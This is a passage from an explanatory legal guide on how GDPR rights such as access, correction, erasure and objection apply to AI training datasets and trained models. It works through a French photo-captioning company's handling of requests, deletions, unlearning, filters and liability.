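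The argument came up in the UK regulator's consultation on generative AI. According to Slaughter and May's *ICO Gen AI consultation response*, the ICO replied that controllers must assess case by case whether they can identify a person and, if they cannot, give people easy ways to supply more information. The law firm concluded that Article 11 was not the complete solution some respondents had claimed. A&O Shearman's *ICO publish outcome report on AI consultation series* adds that the ICO was concerned about generative AI developers not letting people exercise their rights effectively, particularly over scraped data.

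In the EU, a developer that deletes all the information it could use to find a person's data is in a weak legal position. Article 12(2) requires controllers to make it easier for people to use their rights. The CNIL also requires scrapers to keep the domain names and full addresses of the pages they copied, and reusers of a public dataset to keep the identity of the source controller. It advises controllers to consider keeping other metadata that makes searches easier, especially if the information is already public and keeping it creates no new risk.

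Keeping links creates a risk for blurred photos, because anyone with the link may be able to open the clear original. The French company should keep the links in a separate table, give few employees access to it, and use it only to answer requests and check sources. Keeping the links also makes it harder to claim that the blurred photos are anonymous, which was already doubtful.

People who suspect their photos are in a dataset but have only their face to identify themselves usually can't use their rights, because the company could find them only by searching everyone's faces. They have to rely on the company to blur or delete photos before training. People who can provide a link, a username or a copy of the photo can still use their rights, as long as the company kept something it can search.

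### Access to the data, its source and its recipients

Article 15 entitles people to know whether a controller is processing their data and, if so, to receive a copy. They can also ask for details such as the purposes, storage period, recipients and source. The first copy is free, and they don't have to explain why they want it.

In Case C-487/21, decided on 4 May 2023, the Court of Justice considered what counts as a copy of personal data. A man had asked CRIF, an Austrian credit information agency, for emails and database extracts containing his data, and CRIF had sent him a summary. The Court held that people are entitled to a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all their data. The reproduction must include extracts from documents or databases if people cannot use their other rights effectively without them.

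The CNIL recommends supplying training data with its annotations and metadata, in a format that is easy to understand. A woman in one of the photos should receive the image, its caption, any location data still in the file and the tag "woman, about 70, smiling". Numerical label codes without a key would not be intelligible.

The copy must not harm other people's rights, including intellectual property and trade secrets. If several people appear in a photo, the company may need to blur the others. It could withhold its confidential labelling manual, but it would struggle to argue that the three words it used to label someone's face are a trade secret. According to recital 63, such concerns should not lead a controller to withhold all information.

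A privacy notice may list categories of recipients, but someone who makes an access request can ask for names. The Court of Justice decided this on 12 January 2023 in Case C-154/21, after Austria's postal service told a man only in general terms who received his data. A controller may limit its answer to categories if it cannot identify the recipients or shows that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

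The French company can easily name its labelling firm and hosting provider. If it publishes the cleaned dataset for anonymous download, it will not know who has copied the photos. The CNIL accepts that naming categories of recipients is enough for open-source publication. For datasets shared with many third parties, the CNIL recommends a login or a programming interface that records who accessed which data. The company should consider this before release, because it cannot identify earlier downloaders if it kept no record of them.

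People are also entitled to any available information about the source of their data. If a dataset combines several sources, the CNIL requires measures to trace each person's data to the right one. Where this is impossible, the person should receive information on all the sources used. For example, if the company merges the university's photos with two purchased collections, it could add a column recording the origin of each file. It could then tell each person which source supplied their data, instead of sending everyone the same list of three.

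### Correcting labels

A photo is rarely inaccurate in itself, so requests for rectification under Article 16 mostly concern captions and tags. The CNIL mentions incorrect or incomplete annotations. For example, a man photographed while waiting for a night bus can ask the company to remove the tag "homeless". If the model does not need the disputed tag, deleting it is usually quicker than discussing the right wording.

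Accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. In *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017), the Court of Justice held that wrong answers in an exam script are not inaccurate data, because the script is meant to record what the candidate knew. Similarly, a researcher studying how annotators misjudge people's ages needs their wrong guesses. The researcher could keep "about 70" as a record of an annotator's guess and add the person's real age. The French company has no such reason to keep the guess, because it would be training its model on the guess as if it were the person's real age.

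### Erasure and restriction

People can require erasure only if one of the six grounds in Article 17(1) applies.

| Ground for erasure | Example from AI development |
|---|---|
| The controller no longer needs the data for its purpose | Training and testing have ended, and the company has no lawful reason to keep the photos |
| The person withdraws consent and no other legal basis applies | A paid volunteer withdraws consent for voice recordings |
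| The person objects and the controller has no overriding legitimate grounds | Someone objects to a compromising photo |
| The processing is unlawful | A caption reveals an illness and no Article 9 exception applies |
| EU or national law requires erasure | A law sets a deletion date that has passed |
| The data was collected in offering online services directly to a child, under the GDPR's rules on children's consent | A children's app collected drawings and voice messages |

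If none of these grounds applies, the company may keep the photo even though the person wants it deleted. Article 17(3) also has exceptions, for example for freedom of expression and legal claims.

People may have to reveal something about themselves to show that their data is sensitive. For example, a man might tell the company that a photo of him in a waiting room was taken at a cancer clinic, a detail its staff had not noticed. Under the EDPB's draft, the controller should delete sensitive data on request if the request plausibly indicates that Article 9 prohibits its use. Asking for a medical certificate would therefore be excessive, and would give the company even more health data.

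Article 18 lets people who dispute the accuracy of their data have it restricted while the company checks it. People who object to the use of their data can have it restricted until it is clear whose grounds prevail. The company can still store restricted data, but it can otherwise use it only with the person's consent, for legal claims, to protect somebody else's rights or for an important public interest. Training does not fall under the last three, so it requires consent. The simplest way to restrict a file is to move it to a folder that the training program cannot read. Otherwise, the company might train on the file during the month it spends considering the objection.

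A person can also choose restriction over erasure if the processing is unlawful. Someone who plans to sue over a stolen photo may want the company to keep its copy as evidence but stop using it.

### Why portability seldom applies

Article 20 lets people receive their data in a machine-readable format and transfer it to another controller. It applies only to automated processing based on consent or a contract, and only to data that the person provided to the controller. The French company relies on legitimate interest and obtained the photos from the university, so the right does not apply. People in the photos can still obtain a copy of them under the right of access. A developer that records volunteers with their consent would have to hand over the recordings on request.

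### Objections and opt-out lists

Because the company relies on legitimate interest, people can object under Article 21 at any time for reasons relating to their particular situation. Examples from the CNIL include compromising photographs in a dataset and statements someone made online as a minor. Once someone objects, the company must stop using the data unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims.

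This is harder for the company than the balancing test it carried out before training. That test covered the whole dataset and thousands of people whose circumstances the company did not know. The company now has to consider one person's reasons, and an ordinary commercial interest in a better model is unlikely to be compelling if the model would work equally well without that photo. A bank might have a stronger case for keeping a convicted fraudster's transactions in a fraud detector's training data, since removing such records when their subjects ask could leave the detector unable to recognise the fraud.

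For models subject to the GDPR, the CNIL says the outcome of a request depends in particular on the risk that training data leaks and the harm this could cause. An organisation can therefore more easily defend refusing a request about a harmless product review than one about a diary entry.

Someone who simply dislikes AI may not have a reason relating to their particular situation, but an opt-out list can cover them too. The CNIL, which calls it a "black list", and the EDPB suggest letting people register the information that identifies them on particular websites.

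| | Objection under Article 21 | Voluntary opt-out list |
|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory for the controller? | Yes, if it relies on legitimate interest or a public task | No, but it can count as an extra safeguard in the balancing test |
| Does the person need a reason? | Yes, one relating to their situation | No, if the controller offers an unconditional opt-out |
| When can people use it? | At any time during the processing | Before collection too, or until a date the controller sets |
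| Can the controller refuse? | Only on compelling legitimate grounds or for legal claims | Only under the conditions it announced |

People can still object under Article 21 after an opt-out period ends. If a company lets people opt out without giving a reason until 1 June, someone who writes on 2 June still has the right to object.

An opt-out list itself contains personal data about the people who opted out. The company needs enough information to recognise their photos in later downloads, though an account name or an image fingerprint may be enough. The CNIL accepts that a controller offering such a safeguard may process data to identify the people who use it. The company should not use the list for anything else.

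### Why training alone does not trigger Article 22

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Training adjusts a model's parameters and involves no decision about the people in the data. For example, a bank does not offer or refuse someone a loan by including their old loan in a training set.

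Article 22 can apply later, when somebody uses the finished model. If the bank lets the model reject loan applications without human involvement, the applicants can invoke the article whether or not their data was used in training. In December 2023, the Court of Justice extended this protection in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Article 22 may therefore affect the supplier of a scoring model as well as its customer.

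Article 22, which covers solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, can also apply before training is complete. If a company's software marked people in the dataset as probable fraudsters and automatically closed their accounts, the closures could fall under the article even though the company collected the data for training.

### What national law and research exceptions allow

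Article 23 allows EU or national legislation to restrict people's rights in order to protect interests such as national security, criminal investigations, other important public interests, or the rights of others. The restriction must respect the essence of fundamental rights and be necessary and proportionate. Where relevant, the legislation must also specify matters such as its purpose, the data it covers and the safeguards against abuse.

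A company cannot restrict people's data protection rights through its terms of use or a clause in a dataset licence. If it relies on Article 23 to refuse a request, it should be able to name the law that allows the refusal and explain why that law covers the request. The CNIL requires a controller that uses certain derogations to inform people of the restrictions in advance and to explain each refusal.

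Research has separate exceptions, and they differ from right to right:

| Right | Exception for scientific research |
|---|---|
| Access, rectification and restriction | Article 89(2) lets EU or national law create exceptions |
| Erasure | Article 17(3)(d) creates an exception directly |
| Objection | Article 21(6) excludes it where the processing is necessary for a public-interest task; Article 89(2) lets EU or national law create further exceptions |
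| Portability | None for research; Article 89(3) allows exceptions for archiving in the public interest |

An organisation can rely on an exception under Article 89(2), or refuse erasure on research grounds, only if complying with the request would be likely to make the research impossible or seriously impair it. In France, the CNIL refers to Article 116 of the decree that implements the French Data Protection Act. A university could not refuse an access request just because finding one photo takes an hour. It would have a better argument for refusing to change labels in a fixed test set if laboratories were halfway through a study comparing their models on it.

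The French company cannot use these exceptions for its commercial app. The exceptions may also vary between national laws, so a reuser with research partners in France and Germany should not assume that a refusal valid in one country is valid in the other.

### The UK regulator's expectations of October 2026

The UK GDPR is separate from the EU GDPR, and Parliament has amended it since Brexit, so a company that offers its app in both the UK and the EU may have to comply with both laws.

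On 8 October 2026 the ICO reported on its supervision of companies that develop foundation models, the large general models that other products are built on. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, writes that the ICO chose 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, their UK market share and their use of higher-risk training data. Ten of them, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had changed their practices or committed to do so. The ICO paused its work with the eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into the company's Grok chatbot.

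*Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ICO expects developers that train on personal data to identify a lawful basis, provide meaningful transparency, enable people to exercise their rights, and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk. The ICO's earlier *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* asked for clear and effective processes for requests about training, fine-tuning and output data, and about the model itself. It also asked developers to justify any exemption they used.

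French guidance on these requests is mostly similar. In *Mind the gap*, Alex Jameson of the law firm Bird & Bird finds that UK and EU guidance broadly agree but differ in practical detail, documentation and the treatment of sensitive data. The ICO and the CNIL take similar positions on Article 11, since both want developers to make it easy for people to supply identifying details.

UK and EU legislation have diverged further. UK law now limits the right of access to what a controller can find through a reasonable and proportionate search. Article 15 of the EU's GDPR has no such wording, so the French company cannot rely on that limit when it answers someone in Lyon. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* reports that new UK rules on automated decisions also took effect on 5 February 2026.

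People increasingly use AI to write their access requests, according to the UK ICO's *Subject access requests generated by artificial intelligence* (2026), which explains how to apply the existing rules to them. EU companies are likely to face the same problem. A French company that receives ten pages of legal argument written by a chatbot should likewise look for the actual request and answer it.

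The ten companies' commitments are better evidence of pressure from the regulator than evidence that requests have become easier to make. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives two examples, both about the information companies provide. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for non-users to explain its purposes at different stages of development, and Apple said it would add details about its purposes, safety measures and exclusion filters to its documents. Stan does report stronger ways for people to exercise their rights. But the ICO acknowledged that current training practices make complying with UK law technically difficult, and it is raising the problem with the government.

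### A request with only a username

On 2 February, a man writes to tell the French company that he used to post on the photo-sharing site as "beachdad77". He asks what data the company holds about him, but does not give his real name or any links.

The company kept the university's table of account names and links, so it can search for him and cannot rely on Article 11. It finds 14 photos and, on 4 February, asks him to prove that he controls the account by putting a short code in his profile on the site, so he does not have to provide a passport. He adds the code the next day. If he had lost access to the account, the company could have asked for something else that only the account's owner was likely to have, such as the uncropped originals of two photos.

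On 20 February the company sends him the photos, their captions and the tags that describe him. Two photos also show his neighbours, so the company leaves out the tags about them. It names the labelling firm and the hosting provider, gives him the university's contact details and the album addresses, and tells him how long it will keep the photos. It also explains that he can object, ask for correction or erasure, and complain to the CNIL.

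He replies that one tag describes him as "man, about 65", but he is 48. The company treats this as a new request with its own deadline. It deletes the tag because the model does not need people's ages.

If the university had removed all account names and links before releasing the dataset, the company would instead tell him that it cannot search by username and invite him to send copies of his photos. If he sent three, it would compare their digital fingerprints with the dataset and answer his request for any it found.

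### An objection to a childhood photo

In March a 24-year-old woman sends the company the web address of a photo from the dataset. The photo, which her uncle posted in a public album, shows her in a swimsuit at age nine. Her colleagues have found it, and she wants the company to stop using it. The company has not started training, but the deadline for opting out without giving a reason passed a week earlier.

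A woman shown as a child in a training photo can object under Article 21 even though her uncle chose to publish it, because she is the person it shows. She has given a reason relating to her own situation. The company moves the file out of the training folder the same day and tells the labelling firm to stop working on it. It does not ask for her passport, which would do little to show whether she was the child in the picture.

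The company then considers whether it has compelling grounds to keep the photo. It has almost 2 million others, and its app will describe beach scenes equally well without this one. It accepts the objection, so it must also erase the photo under Article 17(1)(c). Using a fingerprint search, the company finds two cropped copies elsewhere in the dataset and deletes those too.

The photo could come back if the company later downloads an updated version of the dataset. The company therefore keeps the fingerprint on its opt-out list and tells her why. Its reply also includes the university's contact details so that she can object there separately.

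## Carrying deletions through to copies and trained models

The French company has deleted the woman's childhood photo from its own dataset, but the labelling firm may still have a tagged copy, and the hosting provider may have a backup. If the company had already published its cleaned dataset, strangers could have downloaded the photo, and a model trained on it might have retained something about her. Articles 17(2) and 19 of the GDPR cover the copies. No article mentions trained models, so regulators have had to work out how people's ordinary rights apply to them.

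### Who has to be told

Article 19 applies when a controller corrects, erases or restricts personal data under Articles 16 to 18. Article 17(2) adds a duty for a controller that made the data public and must now erase it.

| | Article 19 | Article 17(2) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Correction, erasure or restriction | Erasure of data that the controller made public |
| Who must hear | Each recipient to whom the controller disclosed the data, including processors | Other controllers that are processing the data |
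| What they must hear | What the controller has changed | That the person wants them to erase links to the data and copies of it |
| Limit | Impossibility or disproportionate effort | Reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost |

If the person asks who the recipients are, Article 19 also requires the controller to name them.

Article 17(2) does not cover corrections. If the company publishes a photo with the tag "man, about 65" and later corrects the tag, it must tell the recipients it knows of, but Article 17(2) does not require it to look for the others.

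In *Proximus* (C-129/21), decided in October 2022, the Court of Justice held that when a subscriber withdraws consent, a regulator may require a directory provider to tell both the operator that supplied the subscriber's data and the other directories that received it. A regulator may also order the provider to take reasonable steps to inform search engines. In that case, a Belgian telephone subscriber had asked Proximus to leave him out of its directories, and it removed him. His operator, Telenet, then sent Proximus a routine update that did not mark his details as confidential, and Proximus published them again.

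The French company relies on legitimate interest, so the ruling does not fit its case exactly. But the Court based the duty to inform the supplier on Articles 5(2) and 24, which bind every controller. If the woman agrees, the company should therefore forward her objection to the university. Otherwise the university's next release may include her photo again, just as the subscriber's number reappeared.

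### What a reuser does with an incoming notice

If the university tells the company that it has erased a photo, Article 19 does not expressly require the company to erase its own copy. But the company is a controller, and after receiving the notice it can no longer claim that it did not know of the problem. A notice under Article 17(2) also passes on the person's wish that other controllers erase their copies. The company should treat such a notice as an erasure request and count the one-month deadline from the day it arrives.

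What the company must then do depends on why the university acted:

- If a caption revealed an illness and no exception in Article 9 applied, the company's copy probably has the same defect and should go too.
- If the person objected for personal reasons, the company has to weigh those reasons against its own grounds for keeping the photo.
- If the university corrected a false caption, the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) requires the company to take reasonable steps to correct or delete its version.
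- If the university merely finished its project, the company may still have a lawful use for the photo.

If a deletion notice gives no reason, the company should ask for one. Until it gets an answer, it can move the file out of the training folder.

The company also has to find the file, which is easy with a record number or image fingerprint. A reuser that renumbered the files or threw away the links may be unable to match the notice to a file. The CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), the final version of its how-to sheet, does not require developers to keep the address of every page they scraped, although its 2024 consultation text did. Keeping the source controller's record numbers is still worthwhile, because they reveal little about anyone and let a reuser process hundreds of deletions automatically.

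### Where anonymous downloads break the chain

If the company offers its cleaned dataset for anonymous download, it cannot contact the people who downloaded it. Article 19 does not require notification where this is impossible, but Article 17(2) still requires reasonable steps. The company could publish a new version without the erased photos, post a list of removed record numbers (not web addresses) on the download page, and contact any website it knows is hosting a copy. These steps would not reach a developer who downloaded the files and never came back.

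Publishers therefore have to prepare for deletions before release. The CNIL suggests several measures:

- An application programming interface (API) lets reusers request records from the publisher's server. The publisher can see who fetched what and can stop supplying an erased record. The CNIL recommends this particularly for the riskiest datasets.
- A download log is simpler. It records who took which version, so the publisher knows whom to notify.
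- Clear information about the dataset's versions helps reusers find out whether theirs is out of date.
- A licence clause can oblige reusers to apply corrections, objections and erasures, and to pass them on.

Each measure has a gap. A reuser can store whatever it fetches through an API, and contact addresses in a log go out of date. Someone who finds the dataset on an unofficial mirror may never have accepted the licence. A useful licence clause would set deadlines as well as duties. It might require reusers to check the removal list every month and before each training run, delete listed records within 14 days, and impose the same terms on anyone who receives the data from them.

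When a dataset contains only links, deleting a photo from the original website makes it unavailable to later users of the link, even if the dataset's publisher notifies no one. Such deletions probably explain some of the dead links that the CommonPool auditors found. They do not remove copies that earlier users had already downloaded.

### Withdrawn datasets stay in use

Sometimes a publisher withdraws an entire dataset. In June 2019 Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about 10 million photos of 100,000 people, and Duke University took down DukeMTMC, which contained surveillance video from its campus. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), by Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited these two datasets or a third, Labeled Faces in the Wild. It found that both withdrawn datasets remained available through copies and derivative datasets,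 and that researchers kept using them. They did so in hundreds of papers, according to *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, which summarises press coverage of the study.

*A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) calls datasets that stay in use after their withdrawal "zombie datasets" and reports that Frances Corry, Sasha Luccioni and colleagues traced six popular ones. Withdrawn datasets can also survive as parts of other datasets. According to *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), most of the best-known collections of real faces have disappeared from their original sources, but people frequently redistribute them online.

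*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in an earlier study. Use of the dataset may well have declined, but a search of public projects by dataset name cannot detect a company's private copy or the same faces under another name.

The newest measurement covers official texts rather than personal data. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, checked whether published corrections had reached four public datasets used to train language models. In a dataset of EU law, 1,989 of 2,082 testable corrections (95.5 per cent) were missing. A corpus of research papers contained about 12,200 retracted papers, 79 per cent of which carried no mention of the retraction. These corrections were publicly available, whereas a reuser is much less likely to learn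 that someone asked a university to erase a photo, so deletions of personal data are unlikely to reach copies more reliably. Gracia did not show that the uncorrected texts caused errors in any model's answers.

Deletions are hard to carry through to existing copies partly because of how publishers withdraw data. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) finds no standard process, and creators often remove a dataset without explaining why or telling people to stop using it. Someone who holds an old copy learns very little from a dead link. For the Tiny Images dataset, the website Papers with Code kept the page and added a warning that the dataset had been retracted. If publishers do the same, later reusers can find the retraction when they check a dataset's history.

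### When a trained model is anonymous

Deleting a dataset may not be enough if a model has already been trained on it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine its output. The model doesn't store the original photos as files, but it can still contain personal data. Ireland's regulator asked the EDPB in September 2024 whether models trained on personal data are always anonymous, and the Board answered that some are not.

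Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), two likelihoods must both be insignificant for every person whose data went into the model:

1. that somebody could extract the person's data directly from the model;
2. that somebody could obtain it through queries, intentionally or by accident.

As with datasets, whether a model is anonymous depends on the means people are reasonably likely to use to identify someone, so a company may reach different conclusions about a model that only its staff can query and one whose weights anyone can download. Some models are clearly not anonymous, such as a voice generator fine-tuned to imitate one person, because its purpose is to reproduce that person's data.

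The EDPB expects regulators to look at how the developer chose and reduced the training data, and at the training method. Differential privacy, for example, adds calibrated noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. Regulators should also consider tests of membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a particular record was in the training set, and reconstruction attacks, which try to rebuild the record itself. Passing such tests proves resistance only to the attacks tried. If a regulator cannot confirm from the developer's documents that the developer's measures work, it can find a breach of the accountability principle.

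The French company's model produces text, so it will not reproduce anyone's photo, but it could repeat a caption that gives a man's full name, or name him when a user shows it his picture. Someone with the model's weights has more ways to search for traces of the photos.

The Board's draft anonymisation guidelines compare results with and without one person's records, and that comparison could help here. The company could fine-tune a second model without the man's photos and put the same questions to both. If only the first model names him, that suggests his photos are the source, though the company should repeat the runs because training involves chance. This is practical for a small fine-tuning job but hardly practical for every person in a large language model. The draft guidelines also warn that attacks "can extract data from supposedly-anonymous AI models", as quoted in LexBlog's *EDPB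 guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

### Are the weights themselves personal data?

Hamburg's data protection authority had taken a different position in a discussion paper of July 2024, five months before the Board's opinion, arguing that a large language model does not store personal data. Training turns text into fragments and mathematical relationships between them, and the model uses these to calculate probable sequences. On this view, people can exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs but have no right to erasure from the model itself. Denmark's authority had earlier compared models to statistical reports, which contain conclusions drawn from data about people but not the data itself.

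Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, reject both arguments. They reply that the GDPR applies regardless of format, and that a JPEG file is also unreadable until a program decodes it. They argue that a model, unlike a statistical report, can return a person's details when someone types in that person's name, and that inaccurate or probabilistic output can still identify someone. In an experiment, they also located and edited a fact about a person inside the model GPT-J 6B.

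The point about querying is the most persuasive because it concerns what people can get out of a model. The experiment proves less, because it used the surname of the president of the United States, which must have appeared many times in the training text. Nolte and colleagues cite estimates that language models memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of their training data word for word. They also cite evidence that models memorise repeated data more readily, so a caption that appeared once may have left nothing recoverable.

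The EDPB's test handles this difference better than either general rule. Hamburg's view would exempt a model even if a simple question made it output somebody's address. Treating every language model as personal data would be too broad, because it would include a small model shown by repeated tests to have retained nothing about anyone. But the EDPB's test places a heavy burden on developers, who must show that the risk is insignificant for each person. The CNIL considers that large language models trained on public sources generally contain extractable personal data, especially about public figures.

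The dispute affects even organisations that do not train models. If a model's weights contain personal data, a company that downloads, stores or shares the model is processing that data and needs a legal basis. Under Hamburg's view, merely storing the model would fall outside the GDPR.

### Retraining, filters and unlearning

A developer whose model is not anonymous has three main ways to respond to a deletion.

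| | How it works | Cost | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The developer removes the record and trains the model again | Computing, energy and staff time; requires the remaining training data | Older versions that users have kept |
| Output filter | Software checks the model's answers and blocks or alters personal data | Usually low, but needs testing and upkeep | Everything in the weights |
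| Machine unlearning | The developer alters the model to remove a record's influence without training it again in full | Varies; some methods need a special training design from the start | Traces that a different question or later changes to the model can reveal |

Retraining is the most effective method, according to the CNIL. Nolte and colleagues point out that the electricity alone can cost several million dollars for a large language model. Fine-tuning is much cheaper to repeat. The French company can take the existing model it started from and fine-tune it again without the photo. It has to start from that model because training its current one further would not reliably remove what the photo contributed. If the original developer had also trained on the photo, the company's new run would not remove that earlier trace.

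The CNIL allows developers to collect several requests and retrain periodically. The usual deadline for answering requests still applies, so a developer that retrains once a year needs a filter in the meantime. After retraining, it must supply the updated model to its users, if necessary under a contract that requires them to keep up to date. A developer that has deleted its training data can no longer use this method. The CNIL does not require a controller that cannot identify people to keep the data just for that purpose, and deletion protects everyone else in the dataset.

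A filter is part of the system around the model. The CNIL prefers filters based on general rules to filters based on a list of people who have complained. A rule might detect every personal name in an answer and replace it with a placeholder, which would suit an app that only needs to produce descriptions such as "a man on a bench". A list of names needs strong security and can reveal who is on it. If the system answers questions about everyone except one man, an observer may infer that he was in the training data and objected. The CNIL accepts filters in place of retraining only if the controller shows that they are effective and that users cannot get around them.

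Privacy World, a blog of the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, criticises the EDPB's draft scraping guidelines for overstating what filters achieve. The data stays in the weights, and the filter only stops it from appearing in the output. The blog also objects to the Board's comparison with search engines, which can verifiably remove a result for one person, while a trained model offers nothing similar. The criticism of filters is strongest for published weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter. If the model stays on the company's server, a good filter does reduce the chance that anybody sees the data. But filtering is still not erasure, and the company should not describe it as erasure to the person who asked.

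Unlearning methods are either exact or approximate. Exact methods arrange the training so that part of it can be repeated. In a 2021 design by Bourtoule and colleagues, the developer divides the data into portions, trains a model on each and combines their answers. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model trained on the portion containing it. This design cannot be added to a finished model. Approximate methods adjust the finished weights instead, and are harder to verify.

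Nolte and colleagues used an editing method called MEMIT to change the president's surname in GPT-J 6B from "Trump" to "Macron". The model gave the new answer to the original prompt, and its answer about the Eiffel Tower stayed the same. But when they reworded the prompt about the president, it still answered "Trump".

Larger evaluations published in 2025 also found failures. *MUSE*, by Shi and colleagues, tested eight unlearning methods on language models trained on news articles and Harry Potter books. Most methods made the models less able to repeat the material, but all except one left severe privacy leakage, and many made the models worse at other tasks. The methods also handled repeated requests poorly, which would be a problem for a company that receives objections every week. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, by Zhang and colleagues, found that compressing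 a model by storing its weights less precisely, a routine way to save memory, can restore much of the removed knowledge. With methods designed to preserve the model's general usefulness, an average of 21 per cent of the knowledge meant to be forgotten remained before compression, and 83 per cent remained afterwards.

Regulators do not yet rely on unlearning. In its July 2026 draft on scraping, the EDPB wrote that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model with current techniques. The EDPB suggests that unlearning could replace filters or retraining if it can eventually guarantee deletion. Until then, a developer that uses unlearning should test the result with reworded questions and in every compressed version it distributes.

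### How much effort is proportionate

The CNIL does not expect a developer to retrain its model for every request. It considers the risk and harm of a leak, and also how feasible and costly the remedy is, because these affect the developer's freedom to conduct a business.

In one of its examples, a public figure asks a developer to erase their data from a large language model that correctly describes the public roles of such people. The developer may in principle refuse because retraining would be very expensive. In another, an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of a man's claim when users ask certain questions. The developer must in principle offer him a solution, even though he had not objected to the use of his data for training.

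This approach is sensible for objections, because Article 21 already lets a controller rely on compelling grounds. It has less support in the text where someone withdraws consent and no other legal basis applies, or where the processing was unlawful from the start. Article 17 contains no general exception for expensive deletions. Developers could also benefit from building models that are hard to correct. The CNIL partly addresses this by requiring them to follow technical progress, since they may later have to grant a request they can refuse today.

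Removing people's data is easier before training than after. In its 2024 consultation text, the CNIL advised developers of any model subject to the GDPR to leave a reasonable time between assembling the dataset and training. In the final version, the CNIL dropped this advice and instead asks developers, as a priority, to anonymise the training data or make sure that the finished model is anonymous. It kept a narrower version of the advice in its sheet on informing people, as good practice for particularly sensitive data. Neither version of the advice specifies a number of days.

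A pause before training is still useful, even where the CNIL no longer recommends one. The French company can handle each objection in a few minutes before training, but afterwards it may need to run tests, add a filter and train the model again. However, a pause helps only people who learn about the dataset in time to object before training starts.

### One deletion in the photo example

Suppose the company has finished training and sells its app. It has also licensed a cleaned dataset to research groups, through a login that records each download. On 3 November the man who posted as "beachdad77" writes again, objecting to the use of one of his photos. It shows him asleep on a bench, the caption gives his full name, and his new employer has found it.

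The company already has the record number. It accepts the objection, deletes the photo, caption and tags, and finds one resized duplicate. Its backups expire after 30 days, so it adds the number to a list that its software checks whenever somebody restores a backup. It instructs the labelling firm to delete the photo, including any copy in its staff training samples, and the hosting provider to delete any copy it holds. With the man's agreement, it also forwards his objection to the university.

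Next, the company releases a new version of the research dataset. According to the log, 46 groups downloaded the old one. The company writes to all of them, citing the licence clause, and 41 confirm that they have deleted the photo. Three do not answer and two addresses no longer work. The company tries other contact details for those five and suspends the access of any group that ignores a reminder. It also finds a copy of the dataset on a file-sharing site and asks the site to remove it, but it cannot find out who downloaded that copy.

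The company then tests the model by showing it the photo, crops of it and similar pictures, and by wording the questions in different ways. Staff use a restricted test copy of the photo, which they delete when the request is closed. The model gives the man's surname in 3 of 200 attempts, so the company concludes that the model has probably memorised the caption. The app does not need personal names in its descriptions, so the company switches on a filter that replaces them. When staff repeat the test through the app, the name does not appear.

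Because fine-tuning takes only two days on rented computers, the company would struggle to call retraining disproportionate. It schedules a new run for January to cover all the objections received since the summer. On 28 November it tells the man what it has deleted and whom it has informed, and explains that it needs until 3 February to replace the model. The new version passes the same test on 20 January. The company installs it in the app, deletes the old weights and writes to him again. It tells him about the research groups that never confirmed and the file-sharing site, because those copies may still contain his photo.

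## Who is liable when roles are unclear or the data was unlawful

Suppose the man photographed asleep on a bench loses his new job because of the picture. He can sue the French company for compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR, and he can win even if no regulator has ever looked at the company. The CNIL can fine the company under Article 83. With or without a fine, it can also order the company under Article 58 to stop using data or to delete it.

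| | Compensation (Article 82) | Fine (Article 83) | Corrective order (Article 58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A court | Usually a regulator | A regulator |
| What is needed | A breach, damage, and a causal link between them | A breach | A breach, or for a warning, a likely breach |
| Fault | The defendant must prove that it was not responsible | The regulator must establish intent or negligence | Article 58 does not mention fault |
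| Who benefits | The person harmed | The state | Everyone in the data |

### What counts as damage

Article 82 covers material damage, such as lost wages, and non-material damage, such as distress. Few people lose money because their photo is in a training set, so most claims would be for non-material damage. The Court of Justice has set the main rules since 2023:

- **A breach alone is not enough.** In *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21), a man objected that Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to estimate his political leanings. The Court held that he had to prove actual damage caused by the breach, but that the damage did not have to reach any minimum level of seriousness.
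- **A well-founded fear that somebody will misuse the data can be damage** (C-340/21). A purely hypothetical risk cannot. In *MediaMarktSaturn* (C-687/21), an electronics retailer gave a customer's documents to somebody else and recovered them within half an hour, with no sign that anyone had read them.
- **Losing control of data can be damage**, even for a short time and without further consequences, if the person shows that they really suffered from it (C-200/23).
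- **Compensation makes good the damage and does not punish.** A more serious breach does not increase the award, and courts may not borrow the criteria for fines (C-667/21 and C-741/21).

National law governs the amount of compensation. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered about €100 appropriate for loss of control alone, in a case about data that strangers had scraped from Facebook (VI ZR 10/24). At that rate, 300,000 successful claims against the French company would cost it €30 million. So many successful claims are unlikely, because each person would have to prove damage and most will never learn that they are in the dataset. But people can sue in the country where they live, and a non-profit organisation can claim compensation for people who authorise it to do so, where national law allows this.

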